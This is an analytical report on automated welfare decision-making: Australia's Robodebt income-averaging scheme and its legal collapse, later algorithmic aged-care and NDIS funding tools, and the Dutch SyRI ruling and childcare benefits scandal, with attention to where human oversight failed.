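Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The department compared these reports with the yearly totals that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove an overpayment, because a yearly total doesn't show when a person earned the money.

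The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how staff used to handle these mismatches. According to its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department picked the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

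Officers sometimes divided a person's total pay evenly across a period, a method called income averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they did this relatively rarely. The recipient usually agreed to it, and other evidence suggested that the average would be reliable.

### What the online system changed

Robodebt used the same tax data but treated it as sufficient grounds for a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise.

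| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 reviews a year | 866,857 reviews planned for the first three tax years |
| Who finds the evidence | A compliance officer | The recipient |
| Use of averaging | Rare, usually with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient does not explain the mismatch |
| Period | One year at a time | Several years, going back to 2010–11 |
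| If nobody does anything | No debt | A debt, often with a 10% penalty |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the compliance officer had been a gate, because the department could not claim a debt until the officer had looked into it. Robodebt replaced the gate with a switch held by the recipient, who had to notice a letter and then prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses, some employers had since closed, and the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

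The designers also made it hard to reach a person. They left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and staff had instructions to send callers back to the website.

Human Services had good reason to expect that many people would not respond. In a 2015 trial with 2,600 people, about 60% did not answer, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it. From July 2015, while the website was unfinished, staff ran the scheme by hand and averaged people's income if they didn't respond. The full online version followed in September 2016 and soon sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers used to review in a year.

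Even people who responded could get a false debt. Some logged in and confirmed that the yearly total was right, without any warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had claimed averaged debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

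### Budget savings instead of market rivalry

Human Services, which had no competitors, removed people from the process because the government wanted to cut spending. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014 and later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It expected Robodebt itself to bring in A$1.1 billion before costs, which was possible only if the department handled most cases without staff.

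Officials still faced pressure like that in the displacement argument, because a manager who kept compliance officers in the process would have had to tell ministers that the promised savings were impossible.

Most of the expected savings did not appear. The website worked so badly that Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. At a July 2023 press conference, the prime minister read out the Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to run and wind back and had saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million (Shorten, in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

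### A debt that does not exist

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other 13. The person correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. The employer reports a total of A$26,000 to the tax office, and averaging spreads it over the whole year:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

The system would therefore treat the person as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. How much they would then appear to owe depends on the benefit's rules. Imagine a simple benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone who really earned A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50:

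A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

The apparent overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, and a 10% penalty would add A$585. The person actually owes nothing.

Averaging also understates the person's income by A$1,000 in each of the 13 working fortnights, but the person wasn't claiming benefits then, so there is no underpayment to offset the false debt.

Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and employers didn't have to tell the tax office which part of the year a person had worked. In 2014, Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. Some of these people had been overpaid, but by a different amount. The department knew before the scheme started that averaging nearly always produced the wrong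 figure.

Averaging created a legal problem because the Social Security Act bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, which an average alone can't establish. The law professor Terry Carney, who ruled against averaging as a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, adds that the scheme reversed the burden of proof (Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The government should have had to prove that people owed it money.

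### Warnings from inside the government

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". One of its officials strongly advised against the plan in January 2015. In February Morrison received a document explaining that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes to the law.

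A few weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. Its members had the power to reject the design but reviewed it without knowing its most important feature, much as FAA staff had with MCAS.

The Commission's report concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed the plan no longer relied on averaging. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people Holmes had referred to the agency. It found that a Human Services manager had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they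 prepared the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

Staff who worked on individual cases also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in early 2016 that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. A year later she wrote to the head of Human Services, who did not engage with her concerns, according to the Commission.

### Public complaints and a manual step

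By December 2016, newspapers and social media carried many stories about false debts. Some people first heard of their debts from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining why averaging gave wrong results. Reporters also covered the suicide of a young man who had received a debt notice. The Commission later heard evidence from the mothers of two men who killed themselves.

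The government mostly defended the scheme. The Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

Tudge changed the process in early 2017. Human Services paused averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. A staff member also had to complete a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. This restored a limited human check but did not change the calculation. Staff could not correct the basic error if they were still instructed to treat an average as proof.

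The scheme then grew. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews under the first online version and 928,751 under the next two. About four-fifths of these reviews took place after the problems had become public.

### Tribunal decisions that changed one case at a time

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an official's decision with its own. Appealing was difficult because the debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Even so, several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average alone could not prove them. One important decision came on 8 March 2017, before most of the reviews happened.

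If Human Services thought the decision was wrong, it could have appealed and let a higher level of the tribunal settle the question, and if it thought the decision was right, it should have stopped averaging. It did neither, and instead did what the tribunal ordered for the person who had appealed while continuing to average everybody else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers were unlikely to find out about them.

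The tribunal's members had the time, skill and independence to find the mistake, and repeatedly did, but they controlled only one debt at a time.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, could examine the whole scheme and began doing so in January 2017. Social Services officials met the investigators on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no legislation or case. The Commission concluded that the lawyer had been under pressure.

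Officials first sent the Ombudsman only the new advice. When the investigators asked about the earlier need for legislation, the officials provided the 2014 advice too, but claimed that Human Services had since changed its plan to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always let people do this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct too. It referred neither of the two officials for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

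In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but accepted that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited this report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was legal.

Deception is only part of the explanation. The Ombudsman had both pieces of advice before publishing the report, could see that they conflicted, and decided not to question the legal basis of averaging. Human Services staff also considerably influenced the report's text. The Ombudsman raised the issue again in 2018, but the department persuaded the office to leave it out of a follow-up report.

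The Department of Social Services had one more chance to stop Robodebt in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz sent it a draft opinion that averaging tax data to work out benefits was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

### How the court cases ended averaging

In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, asked the Federal Court to review their debts. A government lawyer advised the Department of Human Services in March that averaging could not prove Masterton owed anything. The department could defend averaging and risk a public ruling against it, or recalculate her debt using other evidence. It chose to recalculate, got a figure of zero, and hoped this would end the case.

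The same lawyers had suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income throughout the period. The government could no longer plausibly defend itself against Amato's case, so it agreed to settle. On 27 November 2019 the judge, Davies, made the agreed orders, which declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

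Eight days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop claiming debts based solely on averaged tax data. Debts would again require real evidence, but not necessarily a human decision-maker, since software could in principle check payslips too.

The court succeeded where the tribunal had failed partly because its declaration was public and applied to the reasoning behind every averaged debt. The threat of a hearing also led Human Services to seek the Solicitor-General's advice. Social Services had shelved the Clayton Utz draft, but the government did not shelve this advice.

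### Refunds and two settlements

A class action began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for refunds. The government then promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel the unpaid debts.

Beach, the Federal Court judge who later dealt with the class action, wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people affected, with 794,000 debts.

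The first settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added about A$112 million in compensation. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and Holmes reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her inquiry published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2024, two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second one a year later.

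Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. What they can receive depends on what happened to them:

- People who lost money to a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750.
- People who did not lose money this way can take A$1,000 if they show that the claim harmed them.
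- Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.
- People who became mentally ill after a death to which a false debt contributed can also apply.

People who received a letter but supplied enough information to avoid an averaged debt receive no compensation, regardless of how long they spent finding their payslips. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, payments are expected to start at the end of 2026. The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, almost nine years after averaging ended.

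Because the government settled, no court has decided whether officials committed misfeasance. Beach thought the case was stronger from 2017 onward, when the problems were well known.

### Which check was missing?

Robodebt removed human review by removing the compliance officer, which did a great deal of harm. Officers had time for only about 20,000 files a year, which limited how many a bad rule could affect. They could also ask an employer for pay records before anyone received a bill.

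Putting an officer back would not have been enough to prevent false debts, because staff used averaging when they ran the scheme by hand in 2015 and again after Tudge added a manual step in 2017. The officer would also have needed permission to reject the average and enough time to find the real figures.

More senior officials had the means to stop the scheme but lacked the motivation. iTnews' *Robodebt report call for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's observation that the system's rules would stay in place until people changed them. Officials could have changed them at any time, and some had known about the legal problem since 2014. Stopping would have meant giving up the savings and, later, admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully. Sterz and colleagues' definition of an effective overseer includes the intention to do the job, which was the element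 most clearly missing here.

The scheme therefore needed oversight by somebody who didn't answer to the officials running it, could see their legal advice, and could stop all the debts based on averaged income at once. The Ombudsman was independent but depended on the departments for information and could only make recommendations. The tribunal could overturn individual debts but not the policy. The Federal Court came closest, but it could act only once somebody brought a case, and the department tried to end the first case before the court ruled.

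The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, some of which would make it harder to withhold information from those who check the government's decisions. It proposed that plans go to Cabinet with legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that the tribunal's successor publish important benefit decisions, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Those on automated decisions have progressed more slowly.

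## Has Australia kept people in automated benefit decisions since Robodebt?

The Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 dealt generally with automated decision-making, which means using software to make, or largely determine, an official decision about a person. More than three years later, Australia still has no general law on the subject. Meanwhile, the government has introduced an aged care system in which software sets people's funding and staff can't change the result, and Parliament has allowed more automation in disability support.

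### Two recommendations to "consider"

Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Wherever an agency automates decisions, the Commission wanted three protections:

- People affected have a clear way to seek a review.
- The agency's website tells people that it uses automation and explains in plain language how the process works.
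- Independent experts can examine the agency's rules and algorithms.

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would check how the systems work technically, whether they are fair and how easy they are to use.

Neither recommendation would require a person to approve each decision, and under both the government would only have to consider acting. So it committed itself to very little when it accepted them in November 2023. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing". The government had also decided to give ministers summaries of legal problems instead of the full legal advice the Commission had wanted them to see. This seems risky after the misleading Cabinet proposal for Robodebt.

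The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation on automated decisions in January 2025. In 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The existing rules have large gaps, which Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, describes in the policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026). The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary. The government's AI policy has mandatory parts, but it doesn't cover software that follows fixed rules, as Robodebt did, so a department could comply fully with the policy and still run a similar scheme.

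Outsiders also struggle to find out where agencies use automation. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a check of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews reports that only four disclosed automating decisions, and that another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Some of the others may not use it, but the public can't tell which.

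Automation had meanwhile caused new problems in the benefits system. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their payments. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the agencies responsible for not updating the automated system when the law changed (*Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, 2025). The agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations.

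### How the aged care tool works

Support at Home, which pays for care in older people's own homes, started on 1 November 2025. The health department uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much support each person gets:

1. An assessor questions the person and enters the answers.
2. An algorithm uses the answers to put the person in a funding class.
3. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for a place.
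4. The official with authority to issue the decision issues that result and cannot substitute another.

Unlike Robodebt, this system has a trained person gather the evidence. But the assessor's judgment affects the result only through the answers. The result doesn't need the assessor's approval and the assessor can't stop it, so the assessor is neither a gate nor a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened got less support than before, according to iTnews.

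The aged care news site HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had heard they would be able to apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, but that this ability disappeared without announcement when the programme began. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, saw this as a betrayal of the group's intentions.

Anyone who disagrees with the result can ask for an internal review, which may take up to 90 days. According to Chaney, the reviewer can't make a new decision either. The reviewer can only reassess the person, enter the new answers and accept whatever the software produces.

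The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 reviews: reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed about 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a bad result, so this is not the tool's overall error rate. But if a reviewer can change a result only by entering different answers, the result must depend a good deal on who asks the questions or when.

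### The case for a fixed result

The department's main argument is that money for aged care is limited and standard rules share it out consistently. This is a reasonable concern, because if assessors could raise a person's funding whenever they thought it right, clients of generous assessors would get more than equally frail clients of strict ones, and other people might wait longer.

The government also had a large backlog. About 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days (Australian National Audit Office, *Aged care single assessment system*). Automation may also reduce bias. Professor Anton van den Hengel argued in evidence to a Senate inquiry into AI that people can measure and correct a machine's bias more easily than a human's (Parliament of Australia, *Automated decision-making*).

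None of these arguments requires a complete ban on overrides. The interview already takes a person's time, so letting the assessor reject an occasional result would probably not lengthen the queue much. The department could keep most of the consistency it wants by asking for written reasons and watching for assessors who override the tool unusually often.

Van den Hengel's argument depends on people being able to examine the algorithm. The department did not publish information about how the tool classifies people until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed the publication but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the results.

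The department and the Ombudsman also disagree about testing. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Both sides may be right, because the department could have tested the questions thoroughly without testing the finished system.

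### Attempts to restore the override

The Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, urged investigators to examine the algorithm as well as the complaints.

Politicians moved faster than the investigation. In June, Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, put forward a bill to let qualified assessors override the tool (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*, 2026). Under the bill, the tool must support assessors' professional judgment, not replace it. Ruston belongs to the Coalition, which was in government throughout Robodebt. Aged Care Insite reports that the Senate passed the bill with support from the Greens and independents, but that it stalled in the lower house, where the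 governing Labor Party moved to shut down debate.

The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, concluded that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not complied with recommendation 17.1 or 17.2. The criticism is fair as it applies to the department's secrecy, but a single department could hardly have created an auditing body for the whole government.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace the tool's result with their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The investigation gives a strong reason to let people correct the tool's mistakes, but it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or count how often they were wrong.

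The department only "noted" the recommendation. The government has promised a review route for exceptional circumstances and expects to open it in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

Chaney complained in September that the government's fix would cover only results that are "clearly incorrect". Software can apply every rule correctly and still give a dying person too little help, and under that wording an official might decide that the result was harsh but not incorrect. The Ombudsman's test would cover that case.

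*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the tool. By then, assessors had gone more than a year without this power, even though the Senate had voted for it, the Ombudsman had recommended it and the skilled staff were still there to use it.

### Automation in disability support

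The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with disabilities. It has been moving towards a process much like the one in aged care, where an assessor records a person's needs and software then generates a budget (Healthed, *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*).

The planned system would also limit what an appeal can achieve. In March 2026 Chaney said the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, would be able to tell the agency to assess a person again and put the new information through the tool, but would not be able to set the budget itself. This would give people less protection on appeal than they had during Robodebt, when tribunal members could cancel a person's debt.

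The government then introduced a bill to control the scheme's costs. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the May budget had forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years and that the Coalition was expected to support the bill. That forecast covers the whole package of cuts, not just automation. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12 on 18 August 2026. Parliament finished passing it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it into law the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The government is introducing the reforms in stages.

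The bill's automation clauses let computers make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion, making a judgment and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that somebody needs a certain kind of help. The government spoke of automating low-value, routine claims that meet clear criteria.

Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the clauses in a June article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). They accept that people aren't always better than machines at making decisions and have few worries about automating simple calculations. But they object that the bill would let software decide a person's support needs and even their access to funding, when weighing up a person's circumstances has no single right answer. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automated decisions but did not specify what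 it had to contain.

Normally, a more senior officer reviews an important NDIS decision if the person affected asks. Santow and Sacher explain that, for automated decisions, the bill also replaced this review with a power for the agency's chief executive to step in at their own discretion. Officials use a similar power in immigration only in highly exceptional cases. Weisenberger writes that the law removes the right of appeal, but Santow and Sacher describe only the loss of ordinary internal review.

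The critics have the better argument about the scope of these clauses. If the government wanted to automate only routine claims, it could have asked for a narrower power. It may use the wider power cautiously, but the guidance limiting that power will be much easier to change than an Act of Parliament.

### A bill for the whole government

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, to put recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 into law. Her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), sets out the main duties. Agencies would have to be open about where they automate decisions and offer a fast, genuine review. For high-risk decisions, a person would have to oversee the system and be able to override it.

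In the March paper on which she based the bill, she proposes that agencies assess the risks before using a system, list it in a public register, and tell people when software has helped decide their case and why. An independent body such as the Ombudsman would enforce the rules. An outside reviewer could remake a high-risk decision by hand instead of running the tool again. Simple decisions with clear rules would need fewer safeguards.

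The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney agrees automation can be faster and more consistent than people at routine work, and can free staff for harder cases. She also concedes that agencies might face a flood of reviews, and that publishing an algorithm could help people game it. Dividing decisions by risk is a sensible way to handle the reviews, though it would give agencies a reason to classify their own systems as low-risk. Her evidence of public support is weaker, because although more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, the 761 responses came from her own constituents.

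The bill had evidently not become law by late November, when the Senate committee was still asking for an override in aged care. It has little chance of passing without support from Labor, which has a majority in the lower house.

Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways for individuals to correct automated decisions but has neglected protection against large-scale harm. The first conclusion seems too generous to the aged care and disability systems, where a successful appeal may only send a person back through the same software.

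Stopping Robodebt did not create a general rule that a person must review automated decisions. The Federal Court's 2019 orders dealt only with averaging, which would have been just as unlawful if a person had done it. The aged care tool and the NDIS clauses have a basis in legislation that Robodebt lacked, so a challenge like Amato's would be much harder to win. Recipients who want a person to be able to overrule the software will probably need Parliament to legislate for it.

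## What changed after the Dutch benefits scandal and the SyRI judgment?

The Netherlands also used software to look for people who might be claiming benefits wrongly, and two of its programmes collapsed. In February 2020 a court struck down the legislation behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), which searched linked government records for signs of fraud. In January 2021 the government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly made thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. Different agencies ran the two programmes with different software, and SyRI did not cause the childcare scandal, though people often confuse them. In both programmes, unlike in Robodebt, officials looked at people's cases before demanding money from them.

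### How SyRI linked people's records

Dutch agencies were comparing their records long before any law mentioned SyRI. In 2005, a project called Waterproof used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Someone who uses very little water may be living with a partner at another address, and so may not be entitled to the higher benefit for single people. But AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) points out that the person may also be frugal, collect rainwater or have a broken meter. The data protection authority criticised Waterproof, and from 2014 SyRI had its own basis in law.

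The English text of the judgment, The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), describes how a SyRI project worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI on a particular area.
2. They sent their records to a central processor, which replaced names and addresses with codes.
3. Software compared the coded records with a risk model and flagged possible fraud.
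4. The processor restored the names of the flagged people and sent their files to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate.
5. The analysts removed what they considered false alarms, and the minister sent the agencies a risk report on each person who remained.
6. The agencies decided whether to investigate.

SyRI could use 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, housing, debts, education and benefits. The risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged a case if the total reached a cut-off. The real values were secret, but suppose very low water use scored 3 points, a sudden rise in savings scored 5, and the cut-off was 7. Only a case with both signs, scoring 8, would go to the analysts.

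A SyRI risk report meant only that somebody seemed worth investigating, and an agency could not penalise anyone on that basis alone. The system therefore had two human checks, first by an analyst and then by an investigator. But the minister could keep a report for up to two years and give it to the police or prosecutors if they asked, and nobody had to tell the person concerned that the report existed.

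SyRI doesn't seem to have caught many people. The Hague District Court counted five projects under the 2014 rules, but AlgorithmWatch reports that only two went ahead. It also cites a 2019 investigation by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which found that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued the government, Rotterdam's mayor stopped a project there in 2019 because of doubts about its legal basis.

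### Why the court ruled against SyRI

Several civil rights groups sued the government in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Their main argument relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a fair balance between what the government gains and what the people affected lose.

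The court agreed with the government that fraud undermines support for social security, that the government should use new technology against it, and that the problem was large enough to justify some intrusion. The claimants argued that SyRI couldn't be necessary because it had not worked, but the court replied that Article 8 does not require proof of effectiveness in advance.

The government lost mainly because it kept the risk model secret. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it would not reveal the warning signs SyRI looked for, in case people changed their behaviour to avoid them. The court therefore couldn't check that description or tell whether SyRI singled out people who were poor or had an immigrant background. This was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. People also couldn't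 challenge a risk report if they didn't know it existed or how SyRI had produced it.

Analysts removed false alarms from SyRI's results, but the court considered this human check insufficient because the way they made the final selection was not public either. Outsiders can't examine a human reviewer's decisions if the review is also secret.

The court also objected to how much data SyRI could use, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that was not eligible. Each agency decided for itself whether its records were necessary, and no independent party assessed the combined intrusion on privacy beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

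On 5 February 2020 the court declared that Section 65 of the act governing SyRI, and the chapter of the decree that set out the details, had no binding effect. The ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest:

- Section 64, which lets agencies share data to fight fraud, remained in force.
- Using risk profiles to decide whom to inspect does not in itself violate Article 8.
- The government did not have to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected.
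- The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The court removed SyRI's legal basis but did not issue a separate ban. AlgorithmWatch describes the judgment as an order to halt SyRI immediately, which was the practical result.

Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, welcome the result but worry that the emphasis on transparency could make discrimination look like a technical problem, when the larger question is whether the government should treat people on benefits this way at all. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, similarly concludes that a court might approve a more open version of SyRI. These criticisms are fair, but disclosure had to come first because a court can hardly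 judge whether a risk model is justified until it knows what the model does.

The government did not appeal the SyRI judgment. It explained why in a letter to parliament dated 23 April, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). No SyRI projects were running, no agency had requested one for some time, and the tool had not proved its worth. The junior minister, Tamara van Ark, still wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards.

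The end of SyRI is therefore weak evidence against the irreversibility premise. The government gave up a system that agencies had almost stopped using, and inspectors could carry on with their ordinary methods. SyRI would have been a much better test if it had been saving the government a billion euros a year.

### How the childcare benefits scandal happened

Working parents in the Netherlands can get a childcare allowance, which covers most of the bill for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' own estimates of their income and hours of care, and works out the final amount later. Parents get the money quickly, but a family can end up owing a large sum after spending the money.

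In 2013 the Dutch media reported that criminal gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits and then leave. Politicians demanded a tougher approach, and the tax authority's extra fraud controls had to recover enough money to cover their cost. As with Robodebt, the pressure came from budgets rather than from competition between firms.

The tax authority began using a risk-classification model that year. It was trained on earlier applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to caseworkers. Until 2018, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority did not need nationality for the score, since entitlement depended on lawful residence, not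 nationality.

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that caseworkers were not told why an application had scored highly. They had to decide whether something was wrong without knowing what had raised the score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it. The score may also have made them more suspicious of ordinary mistakes, though this effect is hard to separate from the suspicion that managers encouraged.

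Officials selected some of the victims themselves, without the software. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated all the parents who used a suspect agency as possible fraudsters. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families, many with an immigrant background, who used an agency in Eindhoven. It did this before establishing that the individual parents had done anything wrong.

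### A small error and a bill for everything

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, even if the children had been in childcare and the missing amount was small.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit is €11,000 and the parent's share is €1,000. The parent has receipts for €11,800, so €200 is missing. If the tax authority reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing payment, the parent would owe about €183:

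€11,000 × (€200 ÷ €12,000) ≈ €183

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed €11,000. The tax authority could repeat this for several years, and some families received bills for tens of thousands of euros. It also refused the usual affordable repayment plan to parents it judged to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It often made this judgment without good evidence.

People were present at every stage. Caseworkers asked for documents, judged whether they were complete, stopped payments and rejected objections. But they often failed to explain in their letters which document was missing, and they believed that the law did not let them reduce the repayment. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed with that reading for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the tax authority could take account of what a parent had actually paid.

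The tax authority had several chances to stop sooner. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice. In August that year the National Ombudsman also called for compensation, but most parents had to wait until journalists and a few members of parliament forced the government to release more information.

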